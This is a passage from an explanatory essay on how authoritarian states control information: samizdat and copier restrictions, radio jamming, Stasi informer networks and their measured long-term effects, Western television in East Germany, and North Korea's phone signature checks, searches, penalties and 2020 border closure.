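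The most successful periodical was the *Chronicle of Current Events*, a bulletin on human rights abuses that the poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya started in April 1968. Readers retyped each issue for their friends. Anyone with news for the editors gave it to the person who had supplied their copy, and that person passed it back along the chain. The editors considered it too risky to print their names and addresses, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *About Samizdat*. An arrested reader could therefore identify a few friends, but probably not the editors.

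The KGB opened a special case against the *Chronicle* and made many searches and arrests in 1973. Its investigators found only one incorrect fact in 27 issues. The pressure interrupted publication for about a year and a half, but in May 1974 the editors released several delayed issues together. The bulletin survived until 1983, although the authorities arrested many of the people who worked on it.

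### Arrests and readers

People risked prison or their jobs, especially if their names became known. In 1966 a court sentenced the writers Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, who had published abroad, to seven and five years in labour camps. Aleksandr Ginzburg, who compiled a record of their trial, and Vera Lashkova, who helped with the typing, went to camps two years later. Mikoyan recalls a smaller case at a research institute, where a secretary let her son-in-law use her typewriter for an illegal journal. He and his friends made only a few dozen copies, but five or six young people went to jail for a year and the secretary lost her job.

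The government could punish people without a trial. Corti's *The Year 1968 in the History of Samizdat* describes the petitions that followed Ginzburg's conviction, which at least 700 people signed. Many of them then lost their jobs, university places or party membership. These penalties took the state very little effort, and they served as a warning to everyone who knew the person punished. Informers, covered in the next section, made it dangerous to pass a text to anyone but close friends.

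Komaromi's database of Soviet samizdat periodicals includes about 300 titles. It cannot show how many people read them, because many copies have disappeared and some journals barely circulated. Each issue of *Nomer*, an art journal from the Urals, existed in a single copy that friends of the editors wrote and painted on. Its successor reached dozens of readers. Parisi (2015) describes samizdat's writers and readers across the Soviet bloc as active but perhaps not very numerous. By comparison, about 147 million Soviet citizens belonged to libraries in 1981. Library staff kept forbidden books in closed stores that did not appear in any public directory.

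The state's control of printed matter was far from total, but it was probably sufficient for two decades. Most Soviet citizens never held a samizdat text, and those who did had little chance of organising on a large scale. When eight people protested in Red Square in August 1968 against the invasion of Czechoslovakia, KGB guards beat and detained them within minutes. However, people could hear a text without holding a copy, and this made control difficult for the government.

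### Foreign radio

Travellers, diplomats and journalists carried samizdat to the West, where foreign stations broadcast it to Soviet listeners. Radio Liberty, an American-funded station in Munich, set up a samizdat unit in 1968 and started a programme that read complete documents on air. By the end of 1971 the unit had selected and reproduced 3,000 texts for broadcast, and by the time it closed in 1992 it had issued more than 6,500. Peter Dornan, who ran it, insisted on checking each text for authenticity because many Western scholars suspected that samizdat was fake or unreliable.

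Soviet engineers tried to drown out the broadcasts by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. They jammed Radio Liberty from its first broadcasts in 1953 until November 1988, but stopped jamming some other stations when relations with the West improved. In September 1986 the KGB chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, and a senior party official, Yegor Ligachev, reported to the party leadership that 13 long-range centres covered about 30 percent of Soviet territory, and that local stations in 81 cities blocked signals up to about 30 kilometres away. According to their report, the whole system covered areas with 100 to 130 million inhabitants, with varying success. The country had about 280 million people.

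Jamming may have cost about as much as the broadcasts it targeted. Western officials often claimed that it cost more, but claims that it cost many times more look doubtful. The report gives the jammers' total transmitting power as about 40,000 kilowatts. Running at that level all year would use some 350 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $18 million at an assumed five cents each, or perhaps twice that after losses in the transmitters. Staff and maintenance at 94 sites would add a good deal. Radio Free Europe, which broadcast mainly to Eastern Europe, and Radio Liberty together cost roughly $100 million a year in the early 1980s. Jamming was harder than broadcasting, because a broadcaster could reach many cities by adding one frequency, which the jammers then had to block separately in each city.

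R. Eugene Parta, who directed Radio Liberty's audience research, estimated that about a quarter of Soviet adults listened to a Western station every week in the late 1970s and 1980s. His team could not run surveys inside the country, so it interviewed tens of thousands of Soviet citizens travelling abroad and adjusted the answers with a statistical model. These travellers were better educated and more trusted by the government than most people, so the adjustments had to be large. Many listeners wanted music or general news more than dissident writing, and fewer people listened to Radio Liberty itself. Even if the true figure was half Parta's estimate, foreign radio reached far more people than typed copies could.

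Samizdat was still dangerous to write or own, but radio could bring a text to millions of people once a single copy had crossed the border. Limiting the number of copies therefore no longer limited the audience.

### What secrecy cost

The economic historian Mark Harrison has compared secret paperwork to a tax on government business. Officials had to register each secret document, record who held it and account for its destruction. The registers were also secret, so they had to be registered too. In later work on the KGB's papers from Soviet Lithuania, Harrison estimated that roughly a third of the paperwork went on managing secrets. The share was probably smaller in an ordinary ministry, which handled fewer secrets than the secret police.

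Siddiqi gives examples of how this worked in offices. In 1954 an engineer at a rocket institute near Moscow lost two copies of a report. A commission found that the report contained no secrets, but because its cover said "secret", staff at the institute and three other research institutions searched for the copies through the autumn, without finding them. In 1969 engineers had typists produce a 350-page report on a machine-tool exhibition they had attended in Paris. A recent order they didn't know about had made all such reports secret, so the First Department told them to copy it out by hand for the typists who handled secret documents. The head of the enterprise eventually persuaded the department to stamp the back of every page instead.

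In 1960 the KGB's leadership complained that mass background checks on employees often became "an empty formality" and wanted fewer of them. But the directives that reduced the number of checks also made the remaining ones more thorough, and the manuals kept growing. According to Lezina, up to 70 percent of the legal acts in force in the late 1980s were secret. A government that fears any leak has little reason to remove a rule, since nobody can prove the rule is unnecessary.

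The harm to science is harder to measure. Fridkin's colleagues lost quick access to foreign papers, and from the early 1960s the KGB tried to reduce the number of scientists travelling abroad. From 1963 the government also classified maps on a large scale and sold public versions that showed rivers and streets in false positions. In computing, the seals on printers must have annoyed users but probably explain little of the Soviet lag behind the West.

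### Why the copier rules ended

The First Departments stopped sealing copiers in the late 1980s, during perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reform programme. The Interior Ministry announced in 1989 that it would stop controlling how organisations acquired, stored and used copying equipment, according to a short history by the office-equipment dealer Cobb Technologies. In the same years, censorship of print weakened and independent publications multiplied.

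One explanation is that new equipment had already made the rules ineffective. Mikoyan calls fast photocopiers a nightmare for the KGB, which could not stop state organisations from importing them. Computers made the seals look absurd, because people could store and change a text without using paper. The new machines probably weakened the controls, but they were still scarce in the 1980s, and nearly all belonged to institutions that the KGB could inspect.

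Another explanation is economic need, though economic trouble probably mattered mainly by persuading Gorbachev that he needed reform. By 1987 a Soviet research institute was designing copiers for civilian use, and locking copiers up every holiday was hardly practical in a country that wanted modern offices. But Soviet scientists had needed copiers since at least the 1950s, when Fridkin's colleagues crowded into his room to use his copier, and the government had ignored them.

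Reform from above is the explanation that best fits the dates, and the end of jamming supports it. Soviet engineers could still jam foreign radio stations in 1988 about as well as they had ten years earlier, so no new technology forced the government to stop. It switched off the jammers because its leaders had changed their minds about what people should be allowed to hear.

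## The Stasi and the cost of watching a population

Soviet officials could seal their photocopiers before a holiday because they had so few. Watching people takes far more labour. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is the best case for estimating how much more, because protesters saved most of its files in 1989 and 1990.

East Germany founded the Stasi in February 1950. Three years later, strikes and demonstrations that the Stasi had not foreseen spread across the country, and it expanded for most of the next three decades. In the region of Frankfurt an der Oder, on the Polish border, it had 533 informers in 1952 and nearly 5,000 in 1985. Its officers generally preferred recruiting informers to making arrests, because an informer could warn them of trouble before it started.

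### Staff and informers

By 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the agency that took over its files after reunification. Historians disagree about the second number. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported it as a new finding by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, which replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000. Another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, objected in 2013 that it may count some people twice, since an informer could have several cover names, and that Stasi lists include people who never reported anything. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, give 142,000 for the 1980s. For a population of 16 million, the ratios are:

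| Group | Number | Inhabitants per member |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 91,015 | 176 |
| Informers (BStU) | 189,000 | 85 |
| Informers (earlier estimate) | 174,000 | 92 |
| Informers (Lichter and colleagues) | 142,000 | 113 |
| Staff and informers together (BStU) | 280,015 | 57 |

Even these ratios overstate how many people were spying. The staff included bodyguards, passport inspectors and about 13,000 soldiers, and some informers only provided logistical help. Informers who actively spied made up 0.38 percent of the population in the average county, or about one person in 260.

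The Stasi was still unusually large. The journalist John Koehler's 1999 book on it popularised the comparison of one secret policeman for every 166 East Germans, one for every 2,000 people under the Gestapo and one for every 5,830 under the KGB. The KGB figure is an arithmetic error, since Koehler's totals of 480,000 employees and 280 million people give one for every 583. The historian Jens Gieseke puts the number of inhabitants per secret police employee at about 595 in the Soviet Union, 867 in Czechoslovakia and 1,574 in Poland. By these figures, the Stasi had more than three times as many staff per inhabitant as the KGB and about nine times as many as the Polish service. The Gestapo needed fewer staff partly because many Germans denounced each other unprompted, whereas the Stasi chose its informers and generally turned volunteers away.

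Historians usually put the Stasi's last annual budget at around 4 billion East German marks, a little over 1 percent of state spending. That is about 250 marks per inhabitant, or perhaps a fifth of an average monthly wage. The government set prices and wages, so the number of staff is probably a better measure of the cost. Roughly one in a hundred working East Germans worked full-time for the Stasi.

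The Stasi's 91,015 employees were far too few to watch everyone constantly. With a 42-hour week, it takes four people to watch one person around the clock. If all the employees had done nothing else, they could have watched about 22,750 people, or 0.14 percent of the population. For everyone else, the Stasi depended on informers and on people's fear that an informer might be present.

Guarding one border was much more effective. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, many of them through Berlin. Then the government built the Berlin Wall and ordered soldiers to shoot people who tried to cross illegally. From 1962 to 1988, about 0.1 percent of the population emigrated each year, and only 6 or 7 percent of those emigrants, roughly 1,000 people a year, crossed illegally.

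### From the informer to the file

A Stasi officer, usually from one of 209 county offices, picked out a person with useful contacts and approached them about becoming an informer. Some agreed out of conviction and others for personal advantage, such as help at work. Officers very rarely forced anyone. The informer kept an ordinary job and friendships, and met the officer regularly in secret, often in a borrowed flat.

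The informer either wrote a report or gave it orally to the officer, who wrote it up. The officer filed it with the informer's other reports and copied parts into the files of the people it mentioned. Matters that seemed important went to the district office and sometimes to Berlin, where an evaluation group summarised them for party leaders.

A report could change at any of these steps. An informer might protect a friend or exaggerate a rival's remarks, and the officer then decided what to write down. In Henke and Engelmann's *Aktenlage*, a collection on the use of Stasi files as evidence, Ulrich Schröter discusses how writers' interests shaped what they recorded. Officers had to show that their informers were productive, so they had a reason to make trivial gossip sound important. Officers also spread partly true rumours to ruin people's reputations, and another officer's informer could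 easily report such a rumour as fact.

How closely the Stasi watched people also depended on where they lived. The heads of its district offices decided how to secure their own territory, with little direction from the minister in Berlin. The district of Karl-Marx-Stadt (now Chemnitz) had 11 percent of the population but about a third of the people under constant observation. Magdeburg had 8 percent of the population but 17 percent of the two million telephone conversations the Stasi tapped. Historians have suggested practical reasons for such differences, such as important factories or a strong opposition, but also the zeal of the local chief, so the thickness of a file may reflect the officer as much as the suspect.

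The surviving files fill 111 kilometres of shelves. According to BStU's *About the archives*, about 51 kilometres came from the Stasi's central archive department and its regional branches, and 60 from its working offices. The cards used to search the files came from some 5,700 indexes and number around 41 million, according to visitBerlin, the city's tourist office.

At ten sheets to the millimetre, 111 kilometres is about 1.1 billion sheets, or 70 for every inhabitant. One person reading a sheet a minute would need more than 9,000 working years to read them all, but the full-time staff together could have done it in about five weeks. Noticing that a remark in one office's files mattered to a case in another's was harder than reading the files, because it meant looking in the right index, a job that computers now make much easier. For secrecy, the Stasi also kept people's names and the details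 of their cases on separate cards, so that few employees could connect them, which made the job harder still.

### Trust, income and unemployment

Lichter and colleagues tried to measure the lasting damage from this surveillance. In a simple comparison across East Germany, people from counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more. This comparison is misleading, possibly because the Stasi recruited more heavily in places where people were already more active and trusting.

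To get around this problem, Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The central government made the laws and economic plans for both counties, but the Stasi chief in one district might recruit more informers than the chief in the other. They also predicted the number of informers in each county from the average in the other counties of its district, and used this prediction instead of the actual number. This removes the effect of reasons for heavy recruitment that were specific to one county, such as a troublesome local church.

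They matched the informer data to a household survey that had covered East Germany since June 1990. It followed people even if they moved, so the researchers could assign everyone to the county where they had lived in 1989. The table gives the estimated effect of one standard deviation more informers, or about 14 more for every 10,000 inhabitants:

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
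| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Time spent unemployed, 1991–2010 | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |
| Education | 0.28 years less |

People from heavily watched counties were less interested in politics immediately after reunification, and the effects on income and unemployment emerged later, by the mid-1990s. Voter turnout was already lower in 1990, two years before people gained the right to read their files, so the shock of discovering who had informed on them cannot explain the lower turnout. The effects were smaller for people born after 1973, who had spent less of their lives under the Stasi.

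The strongest objection to the causal reading is that Stasi districts were also administrative districts. A zealous Stasi chief may have worked alongside an equally zealous party secretary who harmed the local economy in other ways. Lichter and colleagues reply that districts could not make laws and only carried out central decisions, and they find no significant differences in industry or population between the paired counties. They also find that informer numbers do not predict prewar differences in voting or unemployment. This is good evidence that older regional differences do not explain the results, but it cannot rule out differences in how officials carried out the same orders.

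The border made only a modest difference to informer density, which differed by 0.149 percentage points between neighbouring counties in different districts and by 0.121 between neighbours in the same district. Only 14 districts lay outside East Berlin, and the self-employment result falls just short of the usual standard of significance in tests that allow for this small number. Migration also complicates the findings. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), an earlier version of the study, reported that more people left heavily watched counties, but the 2019 version found no significant effect on whether individuals moved away.

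The evidence that informers did lasting harm is fairly convincing, but the size of that harm is much less certain. Lichter and colleagues estimate that without the Stasi, the income gap between East and West Germany would have been about 44 percent smaller. That estimate assumes that informer density falls by 2.84 standard deviations, to zero. Even the least watched county was less than two standard deviations below the average, so the data cannot show what East Germany would have been like without informers.

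### Western television

The government had much less success in keeping out West German television. After the Wall went up in 1961, party youth squads tore down hundreds of roof aerials that pointed west, but the campaign was so unpopular that the authorities soon abandoned it. The law only ever forbade soldiers and police to watch, and propaganda and some harassment did little to stop everyone else.

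Eventually, 85 to 90 percent of East Germans regularly watched Western television. By 1984, about 40 percent of households were connected to shared aerials, which often carried Western channels, and state housing companies sometimes paid to install them. Friehe (2017) notes that for more than 25 years, geography and topography alone determined who could receive these broadcasts. The main area without reception was around Dresden, in the south-east.

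Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this gap to test how Western television affected support for the regime. They used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter before the Wall fell. In the Dresden district, about a third of those who answered ever watched Western television, compared with 98 percent in seven other districts. Viewers and non-viewers differed little in their support, but people who already disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared districts, dividing the difference in support by the difference in viewing. This estimates the effect on people who watched if they could get a signal and otherwise did not.

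Access to Western television made these people more supportive of the regime. They agreed more strongly that they felt attached to East Germany and that its leaders used power in ways they approved of, by between 0.15 and 0.26 points on a four-point scale, depending on the question and method. Viewers were also clearly more satisfied with their options for their free time, which suggests that Western films and entertainment shows made life in East Germany easier to bear. There was weaker evidence that coverage of crime and unemployment put viewers off West Germany.

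Applications to emigrate fit this pattern reasonably well. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Within Dresden, counties without Western television had about twice as many applications as those with at least partial reception. But East Berlin, where reception was good, had the second-highest rate, at 11.8, so television was only one influence.

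The main weakness of the survey evidence is that it compares one district that had poor reception with seven others, so anything else unusual about Dresden could have produced the result. Kern and Hainmueller found that Dresden resembled the other districts in housing, industry and 1946 voting. They got similar results from a 1984 survey, including when they replaced the Dresden respondents with 167 people from Greifswald, a north-eastern town that also had poor reception. They cannot show that older East Germans reacted the same way.

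Local officials reached a similar conclusion from experience. After residents of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, the mayor and party officials told their superiors that people had become more positive about the regime and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. These officials wanted to keep the dish, so they had a reason to say this. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, legalised most private satellite dishes.

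These findings suggest that leakage does not always weaken a ruler. By the standard of total control, the attempt to keep out Western television failed completely, yet the failure seems to have helped the government. A perfectly enforced ban would probably have made East Germans more discontented. The kind of material that leaks and how people use it can matter more than the amount. Western channels carried plenty of critical news about East Germany, but most viewers mainly wanted entertainment.

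Television could still have done more damage in a crisis than in an ordinary year, and Kern later looked for such an effect on the protests of 1989. *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (The Monkey Cage, 2011) summarises his answer as no. *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, by Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, also found no evidence that television played an important part in mobilising protesters. Television did play a part in the opening of the Wall. On the evening of 9 November 1989, West German news programmes reported that the border was open before the guards had orders to open it, and East Berliners went to see for themselves.

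### Why the Stasi did not prevent 1989

Even when East German officials knew about a violation, they could not always act on it. In Marienberg they knew where an illegal satellite dish stood, because it served 4,000 households. When the postal authorities demanded its removal, residents protested so strongly that local party officials recommended leaving it up. The government faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale in the autumn of 1989.

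The Stasi was well informed about the organised opposition. Its report of June 1989 counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 active members and a hard core of about 60. The Stasi also had frank information about the economy. In a confidential conversation in April 1978, the chief economic planner, Gerhard Schürer, discussed the party's economic policies with the Stasi. Andreas Malycha examines this conversation in *Estranged yet Entangled*, a collection on East German history.

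The Stasi knew much less about what everyone else would do. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, far more than the Stasi had listed as activists. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1991 that people under governments like East Germany's hide their real opinions until they see enough others protesting, so even the protesters are surprised by how many join them. Informers could report what people said, but many people did not know what they themselves would do if a crowd formed.

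Another problem was that officers gave their superiors reassuring reports. On 31 August 1989 Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, asked his district chiefs whether another 17 June, the uprising of 1953, was about to break out. One of them replied that it would not, since preventing it was what they were there for. Even good information sometimes had little effect. The party leader, Erich Honecker, said after his fall that he had never paid much attention to the Stasi's reports because he could find the same things in the Western media.

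The leaders' lack of will probably mattered more than gaps in their information. Police, soldiers and factory militias were ready to stop the Leipzig march, but local commanders held them back when they saw the size of the crowd, while the leaders in Berlin hesitated. East German leaders had publicly approved of the Chinese government's use of troops against protesters that June, but did not do the same.

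They also no longer had Soviet backing. *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021), a study of the 1953 uprising, treats Soviet military intervention as decisive in ending it. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept the Soviet troops in East Germany in their barracks. The Stasi had known little in 1953, when the government survived, and a great deal by 1989, when it fell. These two cases suggest, but cannot prove, that Soviet support mattered more than the number of informers. Soviet restraint probably made East German leaders less willing to order the use of force, but it did not make the outcome inevitable, since China's example shows that a communist government could use force without foreign help.

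In November 1989 parliament renamed the ministry the Office for National Security. Its staff began destroying files, and citizens' committees occupied its offices to stop them. According to the DDR Museum's *From scraps of paper to mountains of files*, about 15,000 containers of shredded paper survive.

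## Phones, radios and foreign media in North Korea

If any state today has total control of a technology, it is probably North Korea, a country of about 26 million people that the Kim family has ruled since 1948. Its government has gone much further than East Germany's, which could not stop people from pointing aerials at the West. It controls the receivers, searches homes for them and guards the border that foreign devices would have to cross.

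*Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), a review of 2014 to May 2025 by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes the government as exercising "total control" over its people. The phrase is used loosely, because the review also reports that people still consume banned foreign media despite the growing risk.

### Devices that open only approved files

Almost nobody in North Korea can use the internet, so the government has little need for filters like China's. A closed national network serves mainly research institutes and officials, and legal radios and televisions receive only authorised stations. But mobile phones are common. Between 50 and 80 percent of the population may have owned one by 2022, and people use them for market trading, payments, weather reports and games.

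The government uses digital signatures to control which files these phones can open. When it approves a file, it uses a secret key to compute a code from the file's contents and attaches the code to the file. Each phone holds a matching public key, which can check such a code but cannot produce one. If the code is missing or wrong, the file does not open. Photographs and recordings made on a phone get a different signature, tied to that phone, so they do not open on any other. 38 North's *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2017) describes a further check on the Ullim tablet, where an app must have the government's signature and also be on an approved list that ordinary users cannot edit.

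Soviet officials sealed photocopiers to make copying hard, whereas North Korean phones leave copying easy but use a signature check that makes the copy useless to most people who receive it. A film that few recipients can open is rarely copied further, so it may stop circulating, as a samizdat text did when too few readers retyped it. Because software does the checking, there is also no official to bribe. But the check works only on devices that run the state's software, and people also had imported media players, second-hand computers and smuggled Chinese phones.

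The phones record what their owners do. *Project Reveal*, a technical study of the phone controls by Williams and Schiess, describes both the signature system and Trace Viewer, a program that stores screenshots. In late 2024 Daily NK, a news organisation in Seoul with sources inside North Korea, smuggled out a phone that the BBC then examined. According to Fortune (2025), the phone took a screenshot every five minutes and saved it in a file that the user could see but not open. It also replaced popular South Korean words with approved ones as the user typed.

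North Koreans own about 7 million smartphones. If each is used for two hours a day, the phones take roughly 170 million screenshots daily. An inspector who looked at one every second for eight hours would get through 28,800, so checking them all would take about 5,800 inspectors. The state could probably find that many people, but the inspectors would first have to obtain the screenshots. The screenshots are therefore most useful when an official stops someone and takes the phone.

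Examinations like these are the strongest evidence about North Korean controls because anyone with the device can repeat them. But they cover only a few models and cannot show how many people carry an altered phone or keep a foreign one at home.

### Searches and neighbours

A task force called Group 109 looks for the devices that software cannot control. Its officers search homes without warning or warrants, and inspect computers, radios and televisions. People who left the country recall that in the late 2000s officers would cut the power to an apartment block in the evening, trapping discs in their players, then go door to door to see what everyone had been watching. The tactic worked less well once people had battery-powered players.

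Officials check people's phones in the street for sensitive subjects and South Korean slang. Travellers need a permit to go to another province and must show it at checkpoints. Every household belongs to an *inminban*, a neighbourhood unit whose leader watches the residents and may notice if a family starts turning its lights off later or having more visitors. Everyone must attend weekly self-criticism sessions.

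Williams and Slavney (2024), in *Digital Surveillance in North Korea*, cite estimates that as many as one in 20 North Koreans belongs to the surveillance system. That would be nearly three times the proportion in East Germany, but it seems to include workplace managers and neighbourhood leaders, whom counts of Stasi staff excluded. Williams and Slavney also found cameras spreading through schools, workplaces and main roads. But rural escapees told them of months without electricity, and even people from Pyongyang had it for only several hours a day, so cameras are unlikely to replace surveillance by neighbours in the countryside soon.

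### The law of December 2020

North Korea had always banned foreign media, but in practice the punishment was often mild. Before the pandemic, people caught watching foreign films could pay a bribe, or went home after a course of "revolutionary" education. In December 2020 the government passed the Reactionary Ideology and Culture Rejection Law. In its 2024 report *A Sense of Terror Stronger than a Bullet*, Human Rights Watch sets out most of these penalties:

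| Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Distributing large quantities of foreign media | Up to death |
| Watching South Korean films or series | Can exceed 10 years' forced labour |
| Using an unapproved television, radio or computer | Up to 5 years' hard labour |
| Owning a foreign phone, or altering someone else's phone to avoid censorship | 3 months' hard labour or more |
| Speaking, writing or singing in a South Korean style | Up to 2 years' hard labour |
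| Failing to report a violation | Short-term hard labour |
| Having a child who breaks the law | Fine |

The ban on altering other people's phones suggests that some North Koreans were doing this for friends or customers. The penalty for failing to report others may matter more than it seems. Anyone who knows about a foreign film and stays silent commits an offence, so it is risky to trust even a close friend.

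The government carries out death sentences for distributing foreign media. Escapees told OHCHR that these executions had increased since 2020 and that some were public, but nobody outside the government knows how many there have been. Harsher penalties also let officials demand larger bribes, though they make taking a bribe riskier too.

### Markets, traders and bribes

Foreign films usually entered by the same routes as food. When the state's rationing system collapsed in the 1990s, people survived by trading in private markets, which depended heavily on goods from China. The rivers along the Chinese border are shallow or frozen in places, and small traders paid guards to help them carry goods across. Films and phones were a small but valuable part of this trade. A former trader in the border city of Hyesan told Human Rights Watch that everybody she knew had done something illegal, such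 as trading informally or watching South Korean dramas.

Traders had to pay officials inside the country as well. One woman, who left in 2014, often travelled by train without a permit. When inspectors asked for her documents, she handed over her identity card with money or packets of cigarettes underneath.

Such bribes weaken the system, but they also fund it. Almost all the former senior officials OHCHR interviewed said they could not avoid taking bribes. Their salaries were too low to live on, and they had to raise money for their own offices. Because the government had made it a crime to travel, trade or communicate freely, officials could charge people for letting them do so. The state can therefore keep a large police force on very low pay, but the officers' income depends on people continuing to break the rules.

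OHCHR points out that ordinary people depend on bribery too. They often have no other way to travel, find work or escape a harsh punishment, so a successful campaign against corruption would leave them worse off unless the government also relaxed its rules.

### Who gets out to tell

Nearly all the evidence about daily life comes from people who have left. OHCHR interviewed 314 victims and witnesses. Human Rights Watch drew on interviews with 147 North Koreans abroad, but relied mainly on 32 who knew about recent conditions, including former traders, former officials and people who spoke to relatives at home on smuggled Chinese phones. Williams and Slavney interviewed 40 escapees in 2022 and in 2023 arranged a survey of 100 people still in the country.

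Escapees differ from the people who stayed. Before the closure, most of those who reached South Korea were women, and most came from the provinces beside China, where foreign goods were easiest to get. If, for example, 30 percent of North Koreans had watched South Korean dramas and viewers were four times as likely as others to leave, about 63 percent of escapees would have watched them, more than twice the share in the whole population. Escapees' accounts are therefore much better evidence of what happened or how it worked than of how common it was.

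The survey inside the country avoids this problem but has others. Participants recruited others they knew, and anyone in North Korea who agrees to answer a foreign organisation's questions is unusually brave or trusting. Williams and Slavney acknowledge that they could not draw a random sample. Still, nearly everyone surveyed said that the state had taken their fingerprints, and sampling bias is unlikely to explain that result.

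Since 2020 there have been far fewer escapees to ask:

| Year | North Koreans arriving in South Korea |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 2,706 |
| 2019 | 1,047 |
| 2020 | 229 |
| 2021 | 63 |
| 2022 | 67 |
| 2023 | 196 |

Most of the recent arrivals had already spent a long time in another country, sometimes several years, so they knew little about North Korea during the pandemic. China's travel restrictions also kept some escapees from reaching South Korea, which explains part of the fall in arrivals. Outside observers face a version of the dictator's problem, because they can learn less about what still crosses the border as the government closes it more tightly.

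### Closing the border

In January 2020 North Korea became the first country to close its borders completely because of Covid-19. That August it created a zone one to two kilometres deep along its northern border and ordered guards to shoot any person or animal that entered without permission. Journalists with sources in the country reported that guards had killed 14 people by July 2022. The authorities also reportedly sent more than 2,000 special-forces soldiers to patrol the border and watch the regular guards, many of whom had been living on traders' bribes.

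Human Rights Watch studied the building work by comparing satellite images from 2019 with images from 2022 and 2023. It looked at six stretches of the northern border, which together cover 321 of about 1,370 kilometres. People had used four of them for trade or escape, and the other two were remote. Fences covered 230 kilometres of these stretches in the 2019 images and almost all of them in the later ones. The government had put up 482 kilometres of new fencing, including a second line behind much of the first, and had increased the number of guard posts from 38 to 6,506. Keeping one soldier in each post around the clock, in 12-hour shifts with no days off, would take about 13,000 soldiers for less than a quarter of the border.

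Satellite images cannot show whether anyone is in a guard post or what a wall is made of. A former soldier said that before the pandemic his unit was ordered to build a cement wall but had no cement to build it with. The soldiers set up thick pieces of tree trunk, painted them with watered-down cement and reported that they had finished. He said this happened often. A woman who had lived near the border recalled fences so weak that she could have pushed them over. She and her relative thought people stayed away mainly because they were afraid.

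The border closure gave the state almost total control over the movement of people and bulky goods. Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that the new security had "almost entirely stopped" unauthorised trade across the border. North Koreans in touch with smuggling networks said much the same in 2022 and 2023, and that helping anyone to escape had become almost impossible. But a few well-connected traders could still bring in small packages. In January 2021 the authorities reportedly locked down Hyesan and another city because of smuggling, and a guard in Hyesan had received three years' forced labour for helping to move 600 packets of cigarettes.

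A trader limited to these small packages can bring in little food, but he can carry hundreds of films on a memory card. People could also keep sharing films that arrived before 2020. The closure therefore probably reduced the supply of new films without stopping it, and searches and punishments inside the country may have done more to reduce viewing. OHCHR's evidence that people still watch is fairly convincing, but there is no reliable estimate of how many.

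The virus tested the border closure because, like a text, it can spread from a single case that gets through. The government reported no infections until May 2022, which many experts did not believe. By August it had counted 4.7 million people with fevers, almost a fifth of the population. Limited rail freight had resumed in January 2022, so the virus may have come in with legal trade. The closure may have delayed the epidemic by two years, which was useful in a country with a weak health system, but the delay would have been more useful if the government had not refused millions of vaccine doses.

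### What the closure cost

Official trade with China, which accounts for nearly all of North Korea's foreign trade, fell from about $2.8 billion in 2019 to roughly $0.3 billion in 2021, according to Chinese customs figures. The figures exclude the informal trade that had supplied many private markets.

Households lost income as well as goods. The state requires men and unmarried women to work in assigned jobs that often pay nothing, so many families lived on what a married woman earned in the market. In Hyesan, the authorities limited markets to three hours a day in winter. New roadblocks stretched a three-hour truck journey to seven or eight hours. Travel permits needed more signatures, and each extra official reportedly wanted a bribe, so many traders gave up because trips no longer covered their costs. Bribery thus helped to enforce the rules by making travel too expensive for most people.

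Many escapees told OHCHR that people had died of hunger between 2021 and 2023, but nobody has a reliable count. The damage to health care is better documented. More than 96 percent of children had received routine vaccinations before the pandemic, but the rate fell below 42 percent by mid-2021. No child received them in 2022 because the country had run out of vaccine.

The closure was only partly to blame for the shortages. UN sanctions had cut trade since late 2017, China had enforced them in ways that also stopped food and medical supplies, and the country had been short of food for decades. But the government is largely responsible for how bad the shortages became, because it chose to keep aid workers out and suppress private trade in grain and medicine during a food crisis. The leadership itself suffered little, and it carried out 69 missile tests in 2022.

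### Poverty and bribery

On one reading of this record, a state can come very near to total control if it accepts poverty and isolation. The Tokugawa shoguns and the Soviet leaders left gaps in their controls because they needed their subjects to be fairly productive. North Korea's government closed gaps that its people depended on for food, and it stayed in power. Open challenges to its authority remain almost unheard of. Williams and Slavney think that adding Chinese-style digital surveillance to the existing controls could eliminate nearly all the remaining freedom.

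The other reading puts more weight on the officials. For about 25 years before the closure, North Korea had severe laws, informers everywhere and a guarded border, yet films, phones and people crossed it because hungry guards took bribes. The government tightened the border by making guards more afraid of each other than of poverty, which takes continual effort. It is now pointing cameras at its own security services, apparently to make bribes harder to accept. In late 2023 it raised official wages by as much as 50 times, but most workers receive little or none of what the state owes them, so the need for bribes remains.

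The evidence from 2020 to 2023 favours the first reading at the border, where almost nothing large crossed even though corruption persisted. The second reading fits better for films inside the country. Searches still depend on officers who need money, and a family with a memory card can offer an officer more than the state pays him. Signature checks reduce the opportunities for bribes because fewer people have a device worth hiding, but officers can still take money from those who do.

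### Since the reopening

North Korea let its citizens abroad return in August 2023, and imports from China rose again. China sent back hundreds of escapees after the border partly opened. The order to shoot on sight was still in force in January 2024. Reports on 2025 describe little change in how the state treats information. According to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; North Korea 2025*, the authorities were still punishing people who distributed foreign media and severely restricting aid. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; North Korea* likewise describes freedom of expression and information as severely restricted.

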